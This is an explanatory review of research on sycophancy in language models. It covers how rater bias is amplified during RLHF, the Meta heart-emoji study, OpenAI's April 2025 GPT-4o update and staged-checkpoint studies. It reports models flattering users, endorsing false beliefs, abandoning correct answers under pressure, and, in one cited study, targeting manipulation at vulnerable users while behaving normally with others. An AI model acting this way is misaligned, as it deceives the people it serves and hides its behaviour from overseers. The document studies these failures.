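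Comparing only the warm letter with the plain honest reply would mix up the effects of giving in and of warmth. The letter would score 0.7 lower than the honest reply under the neutral prompt and 0.4 higher under the pleading one. Giving in accounts for 0.6 of that 1.1 shift and warmth for 0.5, but the researchers couldn't separate the two from this comparison alone.

The skew rate only counts which reply wins, so it could miss the problem. If both replies are equally warm, the honest one wins under both prompts, and the skew rate doesn't change. But reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, and the pleading prompt reduces the penalty for forging the letter by more than half.

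A real audit would need many different requests and several controls:

- The plain replies should be as long as the warm ones. Fein and colleagues found that DeBERTa rewarded longer answers while several newer models penalised them, so the extra length of a condolence could count either way.
- The replies should sound equally confident. Reward models in the same study picked the right answer less often when it began with an expression of doubt. A tactful refusal often contains one, such as "your professor may not know".
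- A third prompt should add unemotional details of similar length, perhaps about the course. If those details also help the letter, the reward model is reacting to the longer prompt and not to the student's distress.
- Some users should deserve agreement. The grading prompt in *BiasReducer* (2026) counts validation as sycophancy only when the user's belief is wrong or unsupported. If the student's complaint about her professor were justified, a reward model should favour agreeing with her even when she states her case calmly.

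To find out whether the pleading prompt shifts the reward model's preference more than it shifts people's, the researchers would show raters the same pairs. If raters chose the letter 27% of the time under the neutral prompt and 40% under the pleading one, the reward model would be reproducing their sympathy accurately. If they chose it 27% and 31% of the time, their difference of differences would be only about 0.2, a third of the model's.

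Collecting the human choices would be the most expensive part of this audit. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 31% would require about 2,000 independent choices under each prompt, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues collected 300 judgements for each feature.

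## How does a small bias in labels grow during training?

A bias of a few percentage points in the labels can become a large bias in the finished model, because training favours the replies that score highest instead of matching how often raters chose each kind. How much it grows depends on the starting model, how strongly developers optimise for reward, and what else scores well. The clearest cases from real chatbots involve users' approval of the replies they received, rather than paid raters' labels.

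### From 53% to 77%

Suppose raters who would normally split evenly between giving the grieving student her forged letter and giving her the honest reply instead favour the letter 53% of the time. Strain could cause such a shift, though nobody has measured its effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk follow a shift of this size through the two stages of training.

The reward model turns the 53% preference into a reward gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

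Developers then train the policy, and the objective given earlier has an exact best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

Here λ (written β earlier) is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. Z(x) cancels out in the ratio of two replies' probabilities, so the shift in the labels multiplies the odds of providing the letter by exp(0.12/λ), which is about 3.3 when λ = 0.1. A starting model that provided the letter half the time would then end up providing it about 77% of the time.

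The table repeats the calculation for other penalties, and for a starting model that rarely provides the letter:

| Penalty λ | Odds multiplied by | Letter provided, if 50% at the start | Letter provided, if 5% at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 53% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.27 | 56% | 6.3% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 65% | 8.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% | 37% |
| 0.02 | 406 | 99.8% | 96% |

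With λ = 1 and an even start, the policy reproduces the raters' 53%. Weaker penalties exaggerate it.

The example assumes that the reward model fits the 53% exactly, that the two replies would otherwise have scored the same, that the student always gets one of them, and that training reaches the ideal solution. The 3 points and the values of λ are illustrations, not measurements. A value of λ also means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. The arithmetic would be the same if an AI judge supplied the preferences.

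The assumption of equal scores matters most. Suppose unaffected raters prefer the honest reply 60% to 40%. With λ = 0.1 and a starting policy that gives both replies equally often, the trained policy would provide the letter only 1.7% of the time. A 3-point shift in the labels toward the letter would raise that to 5.6%. The odds of providing the letter more than triple, but the student would still usually get the honest reply. Training amplifies raters' good judgement along with their bias, so a small bias changes the policy's behaviour most when raters would otherwise be almost evenly split.

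### A perfect reward model would not prevent this

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the exaggeration occurs even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In their simplest case, 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other. With no penalty, the best policy gives the majority's choice every time. They call this extreme case "preference collapse".

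The usual penalty does not restore the 51%, because it pulls the policy towards the starting model's behaviour rather than the raters' proportions. Stopping training early helps only because the policy never reaches the lopsided target.

Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the best policy matches the raters' proportions. In experiments with two fairly small models, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by about 29% and 41%. In the student's case, it would bring the 77% back down to 53% but would not remove the original 3 points. Matching proportions is also an odd goal for this request. A model shouldn't forge letters for about half of the students who ask, though it can reasonably suggest coffee to some people and tea to others.

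### What decides the direction of drift

A real policy can write very many replies to the student. Some agree for good reasons, and some score well for reasons unrelated to agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the effect of training across all of them. It defines sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

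Let A be 1 for a reply that endorses the belief and 0 for one that doesn't. Under the ideal solution, the share of endorsing replies changes by exactly:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\; e^{\,r/\lambda}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r/\lambda}\big]}$$

Both parts are calculated over the replies that the starting model would write. If the agreeing replies tend to have larger weights, the covariance is positive and training makes the model more sycophantic. If the correcting replies tend to have larger weights, training makes it less sycophantic.

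When the penalty is strong and the policy moves only a little, the formula reduces to a comparison of average rewards:

$$\text{change} \approx \frac{p(1-p)}{\lambda}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

Here p is the share of the starting model's replies that agree. In the student's case, p = 0.5, the gap is 0.12 and λ = 1, so the formula gives a change of 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03, which matches the 3 points in the table. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives a rise to 80%, but the exact answer is 77%. With λ = 0.05, it gives 110%, which is impossible, so the formula is useless for strong training.

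The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them, and close to zero when it nearly always corrects them. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little agreement to amplify if the model assigns high probability to the facts regardless of what the user believes.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might choose agreement over correction. The agreeing reply may feel more supportive, even to a rater who knows the user is wrong, or the rater may share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, models should become more sycophantic when trained on ratings from people who judge replies to their own prompts than when trained on ratings from independent raters. Shapira and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, but it fits the preference data, where Chatbot Arena's voters leaned furthest towards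 agreement on invalid moral claims.

### When a biased label causes no drift

A majority for agreement in the labels does not guarantee that the model will drift towards it. Shapira and colleagues construct three exceptions.

The first comes from a few agreeing replies that raters almost always reject. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies are mildly flattering, and raters prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are so dangerous that raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But if corrections score zero, the flattering replies score about +0.4 and the dangerous ones about −4.6, so agreement has a lower average score than correction, and gentle training makes it less common.

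That exception is less reassuring than it seems, because with these invented numbers agreement falls only if λ is above about 10, a penalty strong enough to keep the policy almost unchanged. With a weaker penalty, the policy drops the dangerous replies and produces more of the flattering ones, so agreement rises. An auditor who compared average rewards would have predicted a fall.

Rare, excellent corrections can have the opposite effect. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1 and nearly every correction scores 0, but one correction in a hundred is excellent and scores 3. Agreement has the higher average score, so training with λ above about 0.45 makes it more common. Below that, the exponential weighting gives the excellent corrections so much weight that agreement becomes less common. This suggests that a starting model that occasionally produces an excellent correction has some protection,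 provided that the reward model gives that correction a high score.

The third exception arises when no set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices. In Shapira and colleagues' example with four replies, raters usually prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. A reward model has to put the replies in a single order, and the scores that fit best are slightly lower on average for the agreeing replies, even though raters tend to prefer those replies in direct comparisons. This can happen only when that preference is small compared with the reward model's errors.

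### Measurements in open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often agreement scores higher in practice. They used prompts in which a user either adds a tentative answer to a factual question ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 128 replies, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

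Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user suggested an answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Correction had the higher average reward on most prompts, and the theory predicts that optimisation would make a model more honest on those prompts.

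Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Increasing N is another way to push harder for reward, though it doesn't change the model's weights. To write the replies, they used a different model from the ones that had written the 128 replies. As N grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had scored higher.

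Choosing the highest-scoring reply depends only on the order of the scores. If agreeing replies and corrections were equally likely, and every agreeing reply scored slightly above every correction, the best of four replies would agree 94% of the time. A correction could win only if all four replies were corrections. In practice the scores overlap, which makes the effect smaller.

The 30–40% figure is rough. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their two instructions may have changed the style of the replies as well as their content, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an assured or encouraging tone. Some of the prompts also contain no mistake to correct. In one, the question is "What is your favorite color?" and the user suggests blue. In one of the templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts counted towards the total, the share for real misconceptions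 is probably lower. None of the examples they print involves a distressed user.

Shapira and colleagues also compared a supervised fine-tuned model with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, and the second was more sycophantic. This agrees with the general claim but is a weak test of the theory, because it involves one pair of publicly released models and the reward used to train the second may have differed from the three rewards they measured.

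### A penalty for agreeing

If agreement earns too much reward, developers could subtract some. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. When the user's belief is false, every reply that endorses it loses:

$$c = \max\left\{0,\; \lambda \ln \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r/\lambda} \mid \text{agree}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r/\lambda} \mid \text{correct}\big]}\right\}$$

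In the two-reply example, c is 0.12, which cancels the gap and returns the letter to 50%. If corrections already have the advantage, c is zero and nothing changes. Of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Agreeing replies keep their order relative to one another, and so do corrections.

The correction guarantees only that training won't make the model give in more often, so a model that gives in half the time before training will still give in half the time afterward.

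The main difficulty is that developers need to know, for every reply during training, whether the user's belief is false and whether the reply endorses it. A program that detects agreement will sometimes classify a neutral reply as an endorsement, or miss an endorsement made through selective framing, and the policy may learn to exploit those errors. In the student example, the program would have to penalise the forged letter but not the condolences. Calculating c separately for every prompt is also impractical, so developers would probably use one average value, which would be too harsh for some prompts and too lenient for others.

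Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Nobody has shown that the minimal correction preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder penalty would.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Meta has measured amplification in a chatbot with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages did. They then added this score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions:

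| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Training can amplify a superficial habit, as it did with the word "bye." Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. In the version with the most weight on hearts, messages containing "bye" became almost four times as common, and the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original.

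The 28% increase is well supported, but the 9.7% figure is less certain. Each group had a million prompts but so few hearts that the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

The extra hearts were concentrated in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the replies became more cheerful without becoming longer. This is close to sympathy, but Han and colleagues measured tone and approval, not whether the chatbot took users' side more often. Their finding that the reward model sometimes penalised justified refusals, since users seldom give them hearts, is more relevant to the forged letter. Filtering the training data barely reduced this penalty, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

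Even a small group of users can teach a model to misbehave. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes training with simulated users, including in therapy-like conversations. When as few as 2% of the users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to identify them from the context and behaved normally with everyone else. This is consistent with the formula for the best policy, which applies to each prompt separately, so feedback from the other 98% doesn't offset feedback from the 2% if the prompt reveals which kind of user is asking. The model's average behavior over all users would barely change.

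### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a chatbot becoming more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions.

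OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. A few days earlier, in a shorter post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

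Changing the weights of the reward signals can also make a policy agree with users more often, even if no signal becomes more biased. Suppose the primary signal scores a correcting reply 0.3 higher than an agreeing one, while thumbs ratings score the agreeing reply 0.5 higher. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, the correcting reply leads by 0.22. If λ = 0.1 and the policy starts out equally likely to agree or correct, it would agree 10% of the time after training. If the primary signal has 60% of the weight, the agreeing reply leads by 0.02, and the policy would agree 55% of the time. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its signal weights.

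Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. OpenAI had used user approval both to help train the model and to justify releasing it, so the user trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval.

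Accounts differ on how clearly testers warned about sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. A later New York Times report, syndicated in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describes a candidate version known internally as HH. Users preferred it and were more likely to return to it daily, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that it felt off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes that reporting and says the team found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

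OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder reports that this earlier version, from March, also had problems with sycophancy, so the April update worsened an existing tendency.

The episode is good evidence, though not proof, that training can amplify a taste for approval. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal. The episode is much weaker evidence about paid raters' sympathies, because the people pressing thumbs-up were judging replies to their own messages, as Arena voters do. OpenAI does not say whether paid raters' choices contributed to its primary reward signal. If they did, its account would suggest that those raters had been helping to restrain the model.

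## Is the bias the raters' doing, or does it come from elsewhere?

Part of the bias comes from elsewhere. Three openly documented language models were already highly sycophantic before their preference training began, and that training raised their sycophancy scores in fewer than half of the tests. But human raters apparently chose none of the replies that these models learned to prefer, and other language models wrote many of their earlier training examples. Raters' preferences could have influenced the three models through those examples, and we can't tell whether they did by comparing one training stage with the next.

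### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Most developers release only the finished model, so outsiders can't see when a habit appeared. SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 are exceptions. Their developers released checkpoints and published the training recipes. The checkpoints are copies of the model from each main stage of training. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, for instance, gives the exact data mixtures.

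Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy benchmarks on these checkpoints. SycEval asks maths and medical questions, disputes the model's answer, and counts how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. Some of its rebuttals include invented expertise or a fake citation. In the opinion test, users describe themselves and their views, then ask what the model thinks, so a model that ignored their views would agree about 50% of the time. The third benchmark is ELEPHANT, which measures how far replies protect the user's self-image. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies:

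| Benchmark | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Finished model | Change during preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 | −5.4 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 | −5.8 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +2.2 |
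| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +7.2 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | −0.8 |

After supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. The average change across all nine was only +0.3 points.

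On ELEPHANT, scores rose by 27 to 35 points between the base model and the end of fine-tuning. The base models' scores are rough, because Yang and colleagues kept only coherent replies, which were fewer than half. Even so, preference training changed the scores much less.

OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during its last training stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This was the largest rise after fine-tuning, and it did not involve preferences.

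### What the 92% includes

The 92% attributed to fine-tuning includes all the agreement the model showed before fine-tuning. Tülu 3's base model agreed with users' opinions 72.1% of the time. Fine-tuning added 12.7 percentage points and preference training another 7.2, so preference training accounted for more than a third of the total rise. By the same calculation, it accounted for about a fifth of OLMo 3's rise on opinions and a ninth of its rise on ELEPHANT.

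Agreement from a base model may not be flattery either. A base model continues text and hasn't been trained to act as an assistant. The opinion prompts begin in the user's voice ("Hello, my name is Mark"), so a base model that agrees with Mark may just be continuing to write as Mark.

In the SycEval results, all three models gave up right answers less often after fine-tuning than their base models did. But SmolLM3's rate had fallen to 24.5% at an intermediate checkpoint, and fine-tuning then raised it to 53.4%, so the results don't show that fine-tuning simply raises or lowers the rate.

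The average ELEPHANT scores hide some large changes. One part of the benchmark uses Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 validated these posters from 74.0% to 87.6%, but lowered SmolLM3's from 61.4% to 51.7% and Tülu 3's from 55.6% to 51.1%. Vague advice on the same posts became more common in OLMo 3 (up 18.1 points) and Tülu 3 (up 15.7), but Yang and colleagues left that measure out of their average. If they had averaged all seven measures of open-ended replies instead of four, Tülu 3's score would have risen by 1.5 points instead of falling by 0.8, and preference training would have raised the score in five of nine comparisons.

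This still doesn't show that preference training is the main cause of the bias in these models, but it suggests that the training's contribution is larger and less uniform than the 92% figure indicates.

### Who chose the preferred replies?

Yang and colleagues describe preference training as learning from pairs that humans have annotated, and suggest that human preferences may be less responsible for sycophancy than developers' choices of training data. The published recipes don't allow that conclusion, because the preference labels came from elsewhere:

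| Model | Preference pairs | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | About 260,000 | For 125,000 pairs, a fixed rule that a large model's reply beats a small model's. For another 125,000, GPT-4.1 acting as an AI judge. The other 10,000 are synthetic conversations of several turns. |
| Tülu 3 | About 273,000 | An AI judge |
| SmolLM3 | About 169,000 | Tülu 3's preference data, plus pairs made with a large and a small model |

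The descriptions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 come from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The fixed rule is part of delta learning, a method that *Olmo 3* (2025) lists among its preference-tuning steps. The rule assumes that the larger model usually writes the better reply, and nobody reads the two replies to choose between them.

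The three models are also less independent than they look, since SmolLM3 was trained on Tülu 3's data and on the same kind of pairs as OLMo 3, which match a large model's response with a small model's. The study is good evidence that a model can become very sycophantic without direct training on human choices, but it provides little evidence about what would have happened if tired, sympathetic or impartial people had supplied the labels. In PRISM-X, training on people's own scores made models more sycophantic.

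Yang and colleagues examined one set of human preferences using the models' internal activity. For each of 450 questions, they compared each model's activity for an answer that agreed with the user and one that didn't, and averaged the differences to get a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how strongly the replies in 1,000 pairs from Reddit activated it. The reply that users preferred scored higher only 52% to 53% of the time, which is a very slight lean towards sycophancy. However, the voters were ordinary Reddit users, not people hired to compare chatbots.

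### Who wrote the fine-tuning examples?

Fine-tuning may itself pass on human preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models, which had already undergone preference training, wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning examples. Suppose raters at one company reward validation, and that company's chatbot learns to validate. If a second developer fine-tunes a new model on the chatbot's replies, the new model would be sycophantic before its own preference training started, and researchers testing it stage by stage would attribute the sycophancy to fine-tuning.

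Some evidence is consistent with the bias coming from fine-tuning data rather than from raters. Five of SmolLM3's 22 fine-tuning datasets have Qwen3-32B in their names, and it was one of the more sycophantic models in Blank and colleagues' tests. Training a model to sound warm can also make it more sycophantic, so a developer could produce the same result by choosing friendly examples, whatever raters thought of them.

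A direct test would use two checkpoints of one chatbot, one from before preference training on human choices and one from after. Both would answer the same prompts, and researchers would fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each set of replies. If the copy trained on the later checkpoint's replies were more sycophantic, preference training would have influenced it through the fine-tuning examples. Yang and colleagues couldn't run this test with the models they had because frontier developers don't publish the necessary training recipes.

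Yang and colleagues used the sycophancy direction to compare training data. Fine-tuning and preference data activated it about equally on average, but the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all fine-tuning datasets. They conclude that most exposure to sycophancy probably occurs during fine-tuning.

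The printed examples make this hard to accept. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of maths problems, including one about a farmer who weighs his cows to check a news report. The reply begins by explaining which calculation to do and contains no flattery. The direction seems to pick up features of style or subject as well as agreement. Adding it to OLMo 3's activity at the layer used to score the data also had little effect on the model's behaviour, raising sycophancy by only 0.8 points out of 100.

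Another weakness of counting examples is that preference training learns from the difference between two replies. In all three families, the preferred replies activated the direction more than the rejected ones. If the direction measures sycophancy, training on the preference data rewarded it.

### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Blank and colleagues found that preference training can increase sycophancy even when the labels appear to discourage it. They asked OLMo 3 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged it with remarks such as "Are you sure?" It abandoned the right answer 12% of the time after fine-tuning and 32% after preference training.

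Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on SycEval, from 60.5% to 63.8%, for the same stage of the same model. The difference between the two studies probably comes from their tests. Many of SycEval's rebuttals supply a wrong answer and a reason to believe it, which was enough to make the fine-tuned model give in most of the time. Blank and colleagues' main challenges are milder, which leaves more room to see an increase. They never name another answer, and every model gave in more often when the researchers tried some that did. For Tülu 3, both studies found that sycophancy fell during preference training.

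OLMo 3's preference data contain almost nothing that resembles this behaviour. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs include a factual correction from the user, and none of those shows a model abandoning a right answer. An AI judge found that about 6% of the preferred replies agreed with a position the user had taken, as did about 6% of the rejected ones. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a premise, it was preferred 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. Labels like these should have made the model less sycophantic, by the reasoning of Shapira and colleagues.

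The bias seems to come from which models wrote the replies. In the delta-learning half, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred replies and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, and Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often. A model trained on that half alone gave in 35% of the time. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies became the preferred ones, the rate dropped to 0.6%.

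They then trained 15 models on replies from different pairs of writers and compared each result with the quantity

$$\ln\left(\frac{s_C}{s_R}\right)$$

where s_C is how often the writer of the preferred replies gives in to pressure, and s_R is the same rate for the writer of the rejected replies. This log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. It is zero when the two writers are equally sycophantic, about 3.1 for the original Qwen pair and −3.1 for the swapped one.

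The larger models were often both more capable and more sycophantic, so the correlation can't fully separate the two traits. The trained model may be learning the larger model's whole manner of answering, including its tendency to back down. The signal isn't confined to a few bad examples. Removing 60,000 suspicious pairs made little difference, and 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. Six other methods of learning directly from preferred and rejected replies had at least as strong an effect as DPO, while fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase.

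Preference pairs in other datasets can also carry a hidden trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting pairs by how much an instruction such as "You are extremely sycophantic" shifts a model towards the preferred reply. The selected pairs look unrelated to the instruction, but a model trained on them behaves as if it had been given that instruction, even when a different model was used to select the pairs.

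Human raters might cause the same kind of transfer without feeling any sympathy. A rater comparing two answers about tax forms might pick the clearer one, which happens to come from a stronger and more sycophantic model. Thousands of sensible choices like this could make the policy more likely to yield to the grieving student, even though no rater rewarded yielding. Nobody appears to have tested this with human labels. Blank and colleagues also trained on the pairs directly, so a separate reward model might not pass the trait on in the same way. Their measure covers factual questions, not emotional ones.

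### What a reward model inherits

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it already has tendencies before it is trained on any labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues applied the single-word test described earlier to ten reward models built on two families, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of the test's questions and grouped the words with a dictionary that psychologists use. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

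On positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The ten top-scoring answers from Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Gemma-based models also ranked words about care higher. The same split between agency and communion appeared in the original Llama and Gemma models, before any instruction or preference training.

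The formula for the best policy shows another way to compare the two. Rearranging it gives the reward that would turn one model, π₁, into another, π₂:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term c(x) is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Christian and colleagues weighted the log-ratio by how likely the models were to use each word, so that very rare words wouldn't dominate. When they scored the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" was the highest-scoring answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, and "Love" was second from last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

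These reward models could have differed because their developers used different preference data. To rule that out, Christian and colleagues trained new ones from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With about 77,000 preference pairs, it stopped narrowing roughly a third of the way through and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, mitigating the difference took about 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close that gap.

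Many preference datasets, including PRISM, are smaller than this. If two companies trained reward models on PRISM's choices, one starting from Llama and the other from Gemma, the models might score a condolence differently even though the raters were the same people. That is still a guess, because preferring the word "love" is very different from preferring comforting replies, and even more different from preferring to forge a letter, and Christian and colleagues tested neither of those. But their experiment shows that auditing a single reward model can't determine how much of its preferences came from its raters. Researchers would need to train several base models on the same labels and see which preferences they share.

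### A user profile before the question

A finished model can also become more agreeable without further training. Many chatbots store facts about their users and place them before a new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose analysis of preference data found only a modest lean towards agreement, tested how these stored facts affected 14 models.

They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model and tailored to a fictional user. The model answered each message with nothing before it, and again after a one-paragraph profile of that user, a long earlier conversation, or both. The grader from their preference study then checked each reply for unwarranted agreement:

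| What came before the message | Change in unwarranted agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation involving that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about science, maths and code | +2.42 |
| A long conversation involving a fictional user, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about science, maths and code, with no profile | −1.45 |

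Adding someone else's profile made little difference, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the rise. The models seem to have used the information about the person. If the grieving student's profile described her as always having struggled with unfair teachers, a model might be more likely to agree that her professor is cruel.

All 14 models became more agreeable with the matching profile, but the increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Agreement differed more with how open the user seemed to disagreement than with the profile. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

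These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers designed the messages to provoke agreement and the profiles were complete and accurate. In practice, a chatbot's profile of a user may be incomplete or wrong.

The profile changes neither the labels nor the model's weights, so two users could get different amounts of sycophancy from a model that learned from the same raters. Raters may still have had an influence, because earlier preference training could have taught the models to tailor their opinions to the person asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested only finished models. Running the same messages and profiles on the checkpoints of OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 would show the training stage at which a model starts to respond this way.

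## Do emotional appeals make models more compliant?

Emotional appeals don't reliably make models more compliant. Brief emotional remarks barely change how accurately models answer questions, and distress can even make a model refuse harmless requests. The best evidence for an effect concerns agreement with users. Models that researchers trained to sound warm accepted users' mistakes more often, and lost the most accuracy when users were sad, but they refused harmful requests about as often as they had before that training.

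An emotional appeal might make a model's tone warmer, make it agree with something false, or make it grant a request it would otherwise decline. A test of one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others.

### Feelings added to ordinary questions

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a short emotional sentence before questions from six standard tests of maths, medicine, reading, general reasoning, everyday knowledge and social situations. GPT-4o wrote the sentences, which expressed happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger. For example, "I feel like crying over this mess" came before a question about saving money for a holiday. The main experiment used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

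Accuracy usually changed very little. Without emotional wording, the three models scored 94% to 95% on school maths problems, and adding a sentence expressing an emotion before the question never changed a score by more than half a percentage point. Paraphrasing the question as well lowered scores by up to 8 points, so the wording of the problem mattered much more than the user's mood. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. On medical questions, stronger wording ("I am extremely sad") made little further difference, and sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

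This is a weak test of emotional appeals. The questions had fixed answers, the users didn't suggest any, and the model had nothing to decline. Zhao and colleagues measured whether feelings disrupt a model's reasoning, which is separate from all three outcomes above.

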